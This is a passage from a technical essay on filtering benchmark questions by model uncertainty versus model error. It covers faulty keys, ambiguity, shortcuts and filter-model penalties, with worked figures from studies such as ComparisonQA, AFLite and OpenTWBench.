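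Experts would need to check far more questions to detect a realistic difference. Suppose 4.5% of the questions in one set were faulty and 2.25% in the other. Experts would have to judge about 1,000 questions from each set to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If 9.4% of the questions in one set and 4.7% in the other contained shortcuts, about 460 from each would be enough.

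## Whether faulty questions make models sure or unsure

Zong and colleagues discarded the questions on which their filter models were least uncertain, because they expected these to include many that were faulty or had shortcuts. That expectation holds for only some faults. If the models know the subject, discarding low-uncertainty questions tends to remove a question with a wrong answer key but keep one with two right answers.

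### The argument for discarding low uncertainty

The reasoning that Zong and colleagues give has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to write each question from DBpedia descriptions. If a question or its key is wrong, GPT-4o-mini probably relied on its own memory instead.
2. Other models remember similar things, so they confidently give the same wrong answer and match the key.
3. A shortcut also leads models to the keyed answer, so they are again confident and match the key.
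4. Faulty questions and questions with shortcuts therefore tend to have low uncertainty, and discarding low-uncertainty questions removes many of both.

Even if all of this is true, it gives no reason to select questions by model uncertainty rather than by model error. If models match the key on these questions, a rule that keeps only the questions models get wrong will also remove them. Selecting by uncertainty has an advantage only when models are sure of an answer that differs from the key, and the four steps don't predict such cases.

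Zong and colleagues did not report how the models' uncertainty differed between the pairs that experts had marked as bad and the rest, a comparison that would have tested the steps directly. Most of the evidence on the individual steps comes from other studies.

### Wrong answer keys

The wrong-answer rule lowers the share of wrong keys only if models match wrong keys more often than they match right ones. With worked examples in the prompt, each of the six filter models matched the key on 65% to 70% of the questions about obscure entities, nearly all of which were sound. If each model independently matched wrong keys 80% of the time, three or more models would miss only about 10% of the questions with wrong keys, and the rule would discard the rest. If the models instead guessed, matching wrong keys 25% of the time, about 96% of these questions would pass, compared with the estimated 36%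 of all candidates that passed.

Agreement of 80% is plausible for a mistake that many websites repeat, but the filter considered only obscure entities. If GPT-4o-mini is wrong about where a little-known tram ran, Llama and Mistral have probably not learned the same mistake. They could still reach the same wrong answer by guessing from the same cue, such as a Norwegian-sounding name.

GPT-4o-mini could help test the first step. Without the descriptions, its answers matched the key on about 73% of the obscure questions. If the faulty keys came from its memory, its answers should match nearly all of those faulty keys.

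Machine-written questions can also be faulty for reasons unrelated to memory. Goloburda and colleagues gave GPT-5 questions with several right answers and asked it to rewrite each one so that only a chosen answer would be right. The prompt included the chosen answer, so GPT-5 didn't have to remember it. Human checkers still had to edit 67 of the 592 rewritten questions and rejected another 28, which together make up 16%. They were instructed to edit a question when it was incorrect or ambiguous.

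Models should be even less likely to share mistakes made by people. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, which studies how to evaluate a model with few labelled examples. Their method, active testing, uses a second model to predict which examples will be most informative. It worked in most of their experiments but failed when they used Llama-2 70B to guide a test of Llama-2 70B on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative.

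To find out why, they looked at the sentences whose labels the model gave a very low probability. On 45 sentences, the label's probability was below 0.7% (a negative log likelihood above 5), and 75% of these labels were wrong. On 136 sentences, it was below 5% (a negative log likelihood above 3), and 67% of the labels were wrong. Active testing worked again once they removed the 136 sentences.

SST-2 has only two labels, so a model that gives one of them a probability below 0.7% gives the other more than 99.3%, and its entropy is below 0.06 bits. On most of these 45 sentences, the model was almost certain of the right answer, which differed from the label. In the second step, by contrast, models are sure and match the key. Selecting the questions that models get wrong would keep the mislabeled sentences, while discarding questions with low uncertainty would remove them. This is a better reason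 for using uncertainty than the one Zong and colleagues give.

However, about 45 of the 136 sentences had correct labels, so the model was confidently wrong about them. A builder who discarded all 136 would lose some of the hardest correctly labeled examples.

A filter model must also be competent in the subject to be sure of its answer to a faulty question. Llama-2 7B, a tenth of the size, guided the same test successfully, perhaps because it was less sure about the mislabelled sentences and so selected them for checking. ComparisonQA also used small filter models, and its questions were about obscure entities, so the models would often have been unsure of the answer even when the key was right.

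An older method looks for wrong labels in how a model's confidence changes during training. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) describes training a model on a dataset over several passes and recording the probability it gives to each example's label after each pass. With *E* passes and a probability *p*ₑ after pass *e*, the two measures are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\mu)^2}$$

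The average μ is called confidence and the spread σ is called variability. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy to learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous". Examples with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", because the model gives their labels a low probability throughout training. These often turn out to have labelling errors.

This suggests choosing examples with high variability, which should be difficult without being mislabelled. Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) tried this in *SQUARE*, a Korean dataset of sensitive questions and responses. They trained a classifier to judge whether a response was acceptable and chose the responses on which its probabilities varied most between passes. People tended to disagree about these responses too, so Lee and colleagues generated the next batch using only examples on which all three annotators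 agreed. Choosing items with high variability may help a builder avoid wrong labels, but it also brings in items with no clear answer.

### Ambiguous questions

Goloburda and colleagues tested how ambiguity affects model uncertainty by writing three versions of the same question. The first has one right answer, the second has several, any of which the model can give, and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it. In an example of the third kind from their instructions to GPT-5, a question about the first club to win the European Cup, Cup Winners' Cup and UEFA Cup becomes one about the first to win "all three of those tournaments". After human checks, they had 539 triplets, on which they tested 16 uncertainty measures with five models.

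When a question was missing a detail, only 23 of the models' 2,695 responses (under 1%) included a request for clarification. The rest assumed one reading and answered it. This is partly because the prompt instructed the models to provide only the answer, in one sentence. But benchmark prompts often do the same, so the result is still relevant to question selection.

Gemma-3 12B had lower uncertainty on the ambiguous questions than on clear questions it answered wrongly. If a model interprets an ambiguous question the same way each time, its repeated answers agree and its token probabilities can be high. The question can therefore show the same low uncertainty as one the model reliably answers correctly.

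Goloburda and colleagues summarised how well each measure works with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). They discarded answers in order of uncertainty, starting with the highest and stopping at 75%, and tracked the accuracy of the answers that remained. With AUC as the area under the resulting curve, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{measure}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

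Discarding at random gives 0, and discarding every wrong answer before any right one gives 1. For the ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification counted as right. These are the averages over the five models, with the change from clear questions in brackets:

| Measure | Clear questions only | Clear and ambiguous questions | Questions with several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.556 | 0.415 (−0.141) | 0.372 (−0.184) |
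| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.555 | 0.372 (−0.183) | 0.394 (−0.160) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.444 (−0.145) | 0.429 (−0.161) |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.427 (−0.217) | 0.392 (−0.252) |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.422 (−0.189) | 0.262 (−0.349) |

Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability lies close in meaning to the model's main answer. Of the 16 measures, it was the best on clear questions and had the largest drop when ambiguous questions were added. The smallest drop for any measure was 0.112.

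Other work found that uncertainty reveals little about whether a question is ambiguous. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) checked whether six measures of uncertainty were higher on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. One ambiguous question asks what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, and both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are reasonable answers. With Llama-3.1 8B, a randomly chosen ambiguous question had higher uncertainty than a clear one only 54% to 57% of the time on two large trivia datasets, where chance is 50%.

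A language model labeled about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, one of these datasets, as ambiguous. Suppose a benchmark builder discarded the least uncertain 20% of such a pool, using a measure that was higher for the ambiguous question in 56% of pairs of one ambiguous and one clear question. If uncertainty is roughly normally distributed in both groups, this would remove about 15% of the ambiguous questions and 21% of the clear ones. The ambiguous share would rise from 16% to 17%.

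Asking a model how many ways it can read a question is a slightly better way to detect ambiguity. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) had a model list clarifications of a question, such as whether "The Office" means the American or the British series, and grouped those with the same meaning. They then computed entropy over the readings rather than the answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, this entropy was higher for an ambiguous input than for a clear one 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method that also compared answers.

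They give two reasons why answers are a poor guide to ambiguity. A model that lacks knowledge about some readings may give the same answer to all of them, which hides the ambiguity. It may also change its answer when only the wording changes, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Different readings sometimes have the same correct answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Such ambiguity does no harm in a benchmark as long as the answers remain the same.

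### Questions with several right answers

A model is usually less certain when a question has several right answers, because if it knows them it may divide its probability among them. In the tests by Goloburda and colleagues, uncertainty therefore predicted mistakes less well, especially for strong models. The PRR of perplexity fell by 0.184 on average but by only 0.02 to 0.09 for the three smaller models, so it must have fallen by about 0.38 on average for Llama-3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. These two models were right on 85% and 92% of the questions with several answers, so much of their uncertainty probably came from choosing between right answers.

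Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why the number of right answers matters. They compare the model's probabilities *p* with a true distribution *p*\*, which says how likely each answer should be, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

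CE is cross-entropy, *H* is entropy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If a question has one right answer, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is −log *p*(right answer). High entropy in the model's probabilities then always means missing knowledge, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't give much of it to the right answer.

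Low entropy usually means that the model's most likely answer is right, but this depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model's average loss, the mean of −ln *p*(right answer), is 0.3, and the model gives one answer a probability of at least 95% on half of the questions. That answer must then be right on at least 80% of those questions, by an argument that Tomov and colleagues use.

When a question has several right answers, neither link holds. One of their questions asks for the name of a princess in *Frozen*. They estimate *p*\* from how often facts appear together in text, which gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model with exactly these probabilities has an entropy of 0.91 bits and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that gives Elsa 0.99 and Anna 0.01 is surer, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, but it is further from *p*\*, with an epistemic uncertainty of 1.29 bits.

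Anna is arguably as correct an answer as Elsa, however often people write about her, so frequency in text is a questionable standard. But Tomov and colleagues also prove, without relying on these estimates, that any set of probabilities a model might give matches one possible true distribution perfectly and is far from another. So no calculation using only the model's probabilities can distinguish missing knowledge from several right answers. In their experiments on questions with several answers, existing measures did little better than chance.

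Combining several models doesn't solve the problem. Another question asks for one component of the fire triangle, which could be heat, fuel or oxygen. If three models are each certain of a different one, they disagree as much as possible, although all three are right.

A ComparisonQA question could have two right options if the famous entity's answer, which is always among the options, is also true of the obscure entity. Suppose all six filter models give each right option a probability of 0.5. Three or more models would miss the keyed option 66% of the time if they chose independently, and 50% of the time if they always chose the same option. Both figures are well above the estimated 36% for all candidates. Each model's entropy would be 1 bit, so a rule that discards only the least uncertain questions would probably also keep this question.

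### Shortcuts

The third step, that shortcuts make models sure and correct, is the most plausible. In the Sydney tram example, a model with no information about the tram can still be almost certain of the answer. But many shortcuts are weaker. If a model can only rule out one wrong option out of four, it is right 33% of the time and its entropy is 1.58 bits, compared with 2 bits if it can't rule out any. If it can rule out two, it is right 50% of the time and its entropy is 1 bit. Discarding the least uncertain questions would often miss these weaker shortcuts, and the wrong-answer rule already removes most questions with very strong ones.

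Zong and colleagues designed a two-round test to separate knowledge from shortcuts and guesses. A model that is right but unsure, or wrong but sure, gets credit only if it correctly judges all four options as true or false in the second round. An open model counts as unsure if its perplexity on the statement marked correct in the answer key, measured without the other options, is above that model's average.

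On questions about obscure entities, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87% to 56% after the second round, and Llama-3.1 8B Instruct's fell from 69% to 55%. GPT-4o surely has more knowledge than a model with 8 billion parameters, so the nearly equal final scores suggest a problem with the test. One possible cause is that the two models' uncertainty came from different measures. GPT-4o stated its own uncertainty in response to a prompt that showed all four options, so a cue in the options could affect the uncertainty it stated.

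The drops also don't show how common shortcuts are. If GPT-4o could solve some of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, lucky guesses would account for about 4.5 points of its accuracy, far less than the 31 points it lost. The remaining loss could come from shortcuts or from the stricter second round.

In the two-round test, a right answer with high uncertainty may indicate a shortcut, whereas the argument for the filter is that shortcuts are linked to low uncertainty. Both can be true if the cue is in the options, because the model can use the cue only when it sees the options. But the Sydney O-Class Tram's cue is in its name, so a statement that it ran in Sydney probably has low perplexity even without the other options. The two-round test could therefore mistake this shortcut for knowledge.

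An options-only test checks for shortcuts more directly by showing the model the options without the question. With four options, accuracy well above 25% suggests that the options contain clues to the answer, though the model's training data might also have included the benchmark, or the model might have inferred the likely question. Le Bras and colleagues used the same idea when they gave RoBERTa only the second of two sentences.

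ComparisonQA's pairs limit how well a model can do from the options alone. Both questions in a pair have the same four options but different right answers, so a model that always picks the same option from a set can average at most 50% accuracy. ComparisonQA-Hard lacks this protection because it keeps only the question about the obscure entity. A model could do well on it by recognising which option sounds like a fact about something little known.

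An options-only test would also miss the shortcut in the Sydney tram example, because it leaves out the entity's name. To catch that kind of shortcut, a builder would have to show the model only the name and the options.

### Questions written by people

The first two steps of the argument depend on the questions being written by a model. People make mistakes that models rarely share, such as misreading a source or mistyping a date. An exception is an error that the writer copies from a popular source. Most SimpleQA questions cite Wikipedia, and a model that learned the same error from Wikipedia would confidently match the incorrect answer key. The third step doesn't depend on who wrote the questions, since questions written by people contain shortcuts too.

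| Fault | Expected uncertainty | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key that repeats an error the models have learned | Low | Matches the key |
| Wrong key on a subject the models know | Low | Differs from the key |
| Wrong key on a subject the models don't know | High | Usually differs from the key |
| Ambiguous question | Often low, sometimes high | Matches the key if the model chooses the writer's reading |
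| Several right answers, one of them keyed | Usually high | Matches the key only some of the time |
| Strong shortcut | Low | Matches the key |
| Weak shortcut | Fairly high | Matches the key more often than a random guess |

When people write the questions, wrong answer keys on subjects the models know probably become more common relative to errors the models share. The wrong-answer rule keeps questions with these wrong keys, so adding an uncertainty criterion helps a benchmark builder more than the original argument implies, provided that the filter models are strong enough to know the right answers. Having someone check the questions that strong models confidently miss would be better than discarding them all, because about a third of the suspicious labels in the SST-2 example were correct.

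## Difficulty that depends on the models used for selection

Zong and colleagues also object to SimpleQA because its difficulty "is closely related to the models they use". A model used to filter the questions may therefore score lower than an equally capable model that wasn't. The ranking of the other models may also depend on which model did the filtering, and questions that today's filter models get wrong may be easy for next year's models. Selecting by uncertainty doesn't obviously avoid these problems, because the uncertainty is always a particular model's.

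### AFLite with 18 filter models

In 2021, Phang and colleagues studied penalties and rankings by running AFLite with 18 different models. AFLite removes examples that simple classifiers can predict from a model's embeddings. The team filtered two datasets about whether one sentence implies another (MNLI and SNLI) and two multiple-choice tests of common sense (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA), then tested all 18 models on every filtered version. The models, such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, had at most 1.5 billion parameters and needed training on each task, so the results are useful for understanding how filtering works but not for predicting how today's models behave.

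Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model tested. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI examples. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores fell less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, and most models stayed far above chance.

Filtering lowered the filter model's own results the most. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full dataset with its rank on the version it had filtered. No model rose, and all fell, usually by several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall.

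The order of the other models also changed, depending on the filter. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but on MNLI and SNLI the strongest filters distorted the order badly. Some of this distortion is probably noise, because with those filters all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, an average gap of 0.6 points between adjacent models. If 2,000 examples survived, the standard error of each score would be about 1.1 points. The order at the top of MNLI was also fragile before any filtering, since the five best models were within one point of each other.

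Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI example, and their average agreement was about 88% on both full datasets. More worryingly, it was only 73% on the examples that the strongest filter kept. It was about 90% on those that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model did the filtering. The number of examples kept did not fall steadily as the filter models got stronger, so agreement did not fall merely because the filters kept fewer examples. The remaining examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. A ranking based on them therefore depends heavily on examples that people disagree about.

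Phang and colleagues also looked at tests whose writers had tried to fool a particular model, which is closer to how OpenAI built SimpleQA. In the second and third rounds of one such test, ANLI, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. That model later scored well below chance on those questions, while most others scored around chance. This fits the results from AFLite, but Phang and colleagues could check only two filter models this way.

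### SimpleQA's check with Claude

OpenAI's trainers wrote SimpleQA questions to be hard for OpenAI's models, so the questions might have been hard only for those models. Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models as "a good sanity check". Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and Claude 3 Opus 23.5%, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that SimpleQA is probably hard for leading models in general.

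The check rules out the worst case, in which SimpleQA would be easy for every model from another company. But the Claude models scored low partly because they declined to answer many questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined 1%. On the questions they attempted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. The two smaller Claude 3 models declined about three quarters of the questions, so their scores of 5% to 6% are weak evidence of how hard the questions were for them.

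The check also can't show whether selection lowered GPT-4o's score more than Claude's. To find out, OpenAI would need both models' scores on all the candidate questions, including those that trainers abandoned because no response was wrong. If GPT-4o had answered 60% of all candidates correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45%, selection would have cut GPT-4o's lead from 15 points to about nine, and the published scores would be the same.

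How far selection lowers a filter model's score depends on how consistently the model repeats its mistakes. If a model has the same 60% chance of being right on every question, and each attempt is independent, selection has no effect on its later score. If it gives the same answer every time it sees a question, it will miss every question it missed during selection. Real models fall between these two cases, as GPT-4o and o1 did on Humanity's Last Exam.

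### Leaving one model out

A builder can measure the penalty to a filter model by repeating the selection without it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* for multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan. They started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven open models answered incorrectly. For six of the seven models, they report the model's score on the questions selected using only the other models.

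The reported figures let us calculate how much each model's score dropped because it was used as a filter. For example, without gemma-4-31B in the pool, the rule keeps 1,633 questions, and that model answers about 1,001 of them (61.3%) correctly. Adding it to the pool brings in the 63 questions that it alone missed. It still has about 1,001 right answers, but now out of 1,696, so its score falls to 59.0%.

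| Model | Score when left out of the selection | Questions that only this model missed | Score on the published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 75.4% | 17 | 74.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 61.3% | 63 | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.3% | 97 | 53.1% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 56.1% | 53 | 54.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.2% | 74 | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.9% | 191 | 46.9% |

The last two columns are calculated, but the highest and lowest scores match the range that Huang and colleagues report for the pool, 46.9% to 74.6%. The penalty runs from 0.8 points for the strongest model to 6.0 for the weakest. Llama-3.3-70B alone accounts for 11% of the published test. The matching scores also suggest that selection and scoring used the same responses, so a fresh run would probably show smaller penalties.

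The order of the models hardly changed. Nemotron-Super-120B and Gemma-3-27B swapped places when left out, but they were less than a point apart on the full set. A two-point penalty can still matter in a close comparison. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not in the pool, scored 72.0% on all 2,665 questions, against 73.9% for gemma-4-31B. On the published test both scored 59.0%. Gemma-4-31B's lead disappeared, which the 2.3 points it lost as a filter model would explain, although Huang and colleagues take the tie as a sign that selection preserved the ranking.

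The rule in OpenTWBench is lenient, because one wrong answer out of seven is enough to keep a question. Filtering with a single model is much harsher on that model. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on describing time series, has a hard subset made up of questions that Qwen 2.5 Omni got wrong, and compares it with easy questions that Qwen got right. By construction, the gap between the two sets was 100 points for Qwen's selection responses. Five other models also did worse on the hard questions, by 5 to 29 points.

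Rankings can also stay nearly the same after heavy filtering. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, kept 7,262 of 23,250 questions, and the average score of 27 models fell by 20 points. The rank correlation between scores before and after filtering was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order, and 21 of the models moved by at most one place. The gap between the five best and five worst models widened from 26.9 to 32.3 points, whereas the strongest AFLite filters had left all the models with similar scores near chance. Filtering seems to change rankings most when it leaves questions that hardly any model can answer.

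### Scores on ComparisonQA-Hard

Zong and colleagues used uncertainty as well as wrong answers to build ComparisonQA-Hard, so its scores give some idea of whether adding uncertainty solves the problem. The table below compares each model's accuracy on all the questions about obscure entities with its accuracy on the hard subset. Every prompt included worked examples.

| Model | Filter model? | All obscure entities | ComparisonQA-Hard | Fall (points) |
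|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | Yes | 68.0% | 22.4% | 46 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Yes | 68.4% | 24.7% | 44 |
| Falcon2 11B | Yes | 65.9% | 23.7% | 42 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Yes | 69.1% | 27.1% | 42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | 65.5% | 23.7% | 42 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Yes | 67.5% | 31.9% | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 62.9% | 24.0% | 39 |
| Llama-3.2 3B Instruct | No | 62.1% | 28.7% | 33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | No | 62.0% | 28.8% | 33 |
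| Llama-3 8B | No | 61.0% | 28.0% | 33 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | No | 57.3% | 27.1% | 30 |
| Gemma-2 2B | No | 50.9% | 22.8% | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 72.8% | 38.1% | 35 |
| GPT-4o | No | 86.5% | 70.0% | 17 |

Accuracy fell by 36 to 46 points for the six filter models and by 28 to 39 points for the other small open models. The selection rule guarantees part of the filter models' drop. A question stayed in the hard subset only if at least three of the six missed it, so their average accuracy there cannot exceed 50%, at least for the responses used for selection. They averaged 26%, about what guessing would give.

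The filter models were also better to begin with, so their scores had more room to drop. On all the obscure entities they averaged 67%, while the other six small models averaged 59%. On the hard subset they averaged one point less than the others. The clearest case is Llama-3 8B, which comes in a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version, a filter model, was seven points ahead of the basic version on the full set but almost six points behind on the hard subset, where it scored significantly below the 25% expected from guessing. A researcher who looked only at ComparisonQA-Hard would conclude that training Llama-3 to follow instructions had made it worse at answering these questions.

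The true penalty may be larger than this comparison shows. The other six small models all belong to the Llama, Gemma or Mistral families, which also include filter models, and related models tend to make similar mistakes. Mistral 7B, whose instruction-trained version was a filter model, fell the most of the six.

The hard subset separates stronger models better than the full set does. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 14 points on the full set to 32 on the hard subset. The filter made small models indistinguishable from guessers, but it produced a useful test for much stronger models, as long as the questions are sound.

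These scores don't show what selecting by uncertainty alone would do, because wrong answers probably accounted for most of the removals. In theory, selecting by uncertainty should penalise a filter model less than selecting by error, since a model gets many questions right that it is unsure about. Suppose a model answers 67% of a pool correctly. If a builder keeps only the questions the model missed, the model scores zero on them, assuming that it repeats its answers. If the builder instead keeps the half of the pool on which the model is most uncertain, and that uncertainty predicts the model's errors with an AUROC of 75%, its accuracy falls to about 51%. A second model with the same accuracy on the full pool would score about 58% on that half if the first model's uncertainty predicted the second model's errors with an AUROC of only 65%. The filter model would still score seven points lower.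 These figures assume that uncertainty is roughly normally distributed.

### Adding up perplexities

Another weakness of the uncertainty rule in ComparisonQA-Hard is that the models with the highest perplexities may determine which questions stay. Zong and colleagues sorted the questions by the sum of the six models' perplexities and don't mention putting them on a common scale first. Perplexities differ greatly even between models with similar knowledge.

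The published averages illustrate the problem. They are for statements built from the keyed answers, because Zong and colleagues give no figures for the whole questions that the filter used. With a plain prompt, the averages for obscure entities were:

| Filter model | Average perplexity | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 211 | 35% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 117 | 19% |
| Falcon2 11B | 87 | 14% |
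| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 87 | 14% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 66 | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40 | 7% |

A model affects the order of the questions through how much its perplexity varies between them, and this variation usually grows with its average perplexity. A high average alone adds the same amount to every question's total, which leaves the order unchanged. If each model's spread were proportional to its average and the models varied independently, Gemma-2 9B would account for 56% of the variance of the sum and Phi-3.5-mini for 2%. The size of the problem depends on which prompt the filter used, because with worked examples in the prompt, the averages are much closer together and Gemma's share of the total is only 19%.

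Suppose Gemma's perplexity on one question is twice its average, while the other five models are each 20% below theirs. The six perplexities sum to 423 + 318 = 741. On a second question, Gemma is 20% below its average and the other five are each 30% above theirs, so the sum is 169 + 517 = 686. The first question ranks higher, even though five of the six models are more uncertain about the second.

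Ranking the questions within each model solves this. The builder sorts all *N* candidates by one model's perplexity, from lowest to highest, and records each question's position. After doing this for all *M* models, the builder averages the positions:

$$R(q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{r_m(q)}{N}$$

where *r*ₘ(*q*) is the position of question *q* in model *m*'s list. Every model's values now run from almost 0 to 1, whatever the scale of its perplexities. If the first question is at 0.95 in Gemma's list and at 0.40 in the other five, its average is 0.49. If the second is at 0.40 for Gemma and 0.75 for the others, its average is 0.69, so it now ranks higher. Averaging the logarithms of the perplexities would also remove differences in scale, but a model whose logarithms vary more would still have more influence.

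Giving each model equal influence gives more influence to families with more models. Two of the six filter models are closely related versions of Llama, so that family would have a third of the total influence. To correct this, a builder could average the positions within each family before combining them.

### Mixed pools and separate filter models

Phang and colleagues suggested filtering with a varied group of models, which may reduce the penalty for any one of them and make rankings more stable. They warned that this takes more compute and that the filter would still favour examples on which people disagree.

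*ARCH-B* (2026) used such a mixed pool, with one model each from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. From 2,200 machine-generated questions, the builders took the 1,013 that at most two of the four models answered correctly and reviewed them by hand. All four models missed 147 of these, one model was right on 256, and two were right on 610, so the four models' average accuracy on the 1,013 questions was 36%. Spreading the penalty over four companies makes comparisons among them fairer. However, the selection rule caps the average accuracy of only these four models, at 50%, so a model from a fifth company may look better than it is.

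Another remedy is to filter with models that will not be compared afterwards. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues did this in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) for FACTS Parametric, Google's test of 2,104 factual questions that models must answer from memory. They gave the candidate questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and kept only those that all five got wrong. The main leaderboard compares closed models such as Gemini, GPT and Claude, so none of the models on it was used to filter the questions.

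Filtering with the five open-weight models removes the direct penalty for the closed models, but any of those five would score unfairly low if added to the comparison. Closed models that share training data or methods with the filter models may also share some of their mistakes, as the related models on ComparisonQA-Hard apparently did.

Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a large part in the selection. Using web search, it supplied the provisional answers against which the open-weight models were judged. Questions that Gemini had answered wrongly would probably have passed the filter, so Cheng and colleagues had three people check every question and answer against the web, and they corrected or discarded the bad ones. Even after this check, the remaining questions were limited to those for which Gemini had found an answer that Wikipedia supported, or one close to it.

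Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the final responses. Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel that included OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and the ranking stayed the same. That makes bias in the grading less likely, but it doesn't test whether the choice of questions favoured Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 76.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro second with 63.2%, ahead of Grok 4 at 58.6%. These results may reflect how much the Gemini models know rather than the choice of questions. Cheng and colleagues could check by having another company's model supply the provisional answers for part of the pool and seeing whether the ranking changes.

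### How quickly a hard test becomes easy

Selecting questions with either a mixed or a separate pool of models does not keep a test hard. Within six weeks of Huang and colleagues finalizing the questions in OpenTWBench, newer or stronger models had outscored the best of the seven filter models. On the public leaderboard, 22 of the 108 models scored above that model, and the best reached 91.6%. FACTS Parametric left less room for improvement, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% when the benchmark came out.

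Removing questions that models can answer through shortcuts can fail in the same way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. For each question, he showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, eight times in random orders, and removed the question if Haiku answered correctly at least five times. Given only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, scored 51.5%.

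One exam question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one changes "minor" to "various". Someone who knows the Civil Code can recognise the real legal phrase without reading the question. GPT-5.6 may also be recognising the legal wording, since Ovcharov found no sign that it had memorised the exam.

The filtering had some effect. When answering without the question, most of the 12 other models he compared scored much higher on the items he removed than on the ones he kept. He later tested 18 models that were not used in the selection and corrected for their tendency to favour certain positions. Fourteen scored within about three points of chance. The exceptions were GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A filter built with one model can therefore produce a test that is free of usable cues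 for most models but not for the strongest ones, whose scores people usually care about most.

A builder who uses low model uncertainty to find questions with shortcuts would have the same difficulty. If a small model can't use a cue, the cue won't make it more certain, and the question will stay in the benchmark. A stronger model would catch more of these questions, but later models may use cues that it misses.

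### Difficulty for students

Uncertainty would be less tied to particular models if it also reflected how hard a question is for people. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024) tested this in *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, using 451 unpublished questions from a biopsychology course in Groningen. On average, 268 students had taken each exam, and 70% of them chose the right option. The researchers asked four open models the same questions with the options in every possible order. They compared each option's average probability with the share of students who had chosen it.

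Across all the questions, the correlations were statistically significant but weak, below 0.5. They were weaker for Mistral 7B and Llama-3 70B, the least and most accurate of the four models, than for the other two. Llama-3 70B answered 90% of the questions correctly, and a model's uncertainty can't be used to identify the questions students find hard if it is nearly always low. Zotos and colleagues expected the relationship to weaken further as models improve.

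*Are You Doubtful?* (2024), a second paper by the same researchers, combines the uncertainty of nine open models and trains a program to predict how many students would answer a question correctly. It uses a larger set of Dutch biopsychology questions, along with questions from the US medical licensing exam and British questions from Cambridge reading tests. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on questions the program had not seen, using the best text features for each exam. Difficulty is the share of students who answered correctly for the Dutch and British exams and a rescaled version for the medical exam, so errors are comparable only within a row.

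| Exam | Questions | Always predicting the average | Text only | Uncertainty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology | 819 | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
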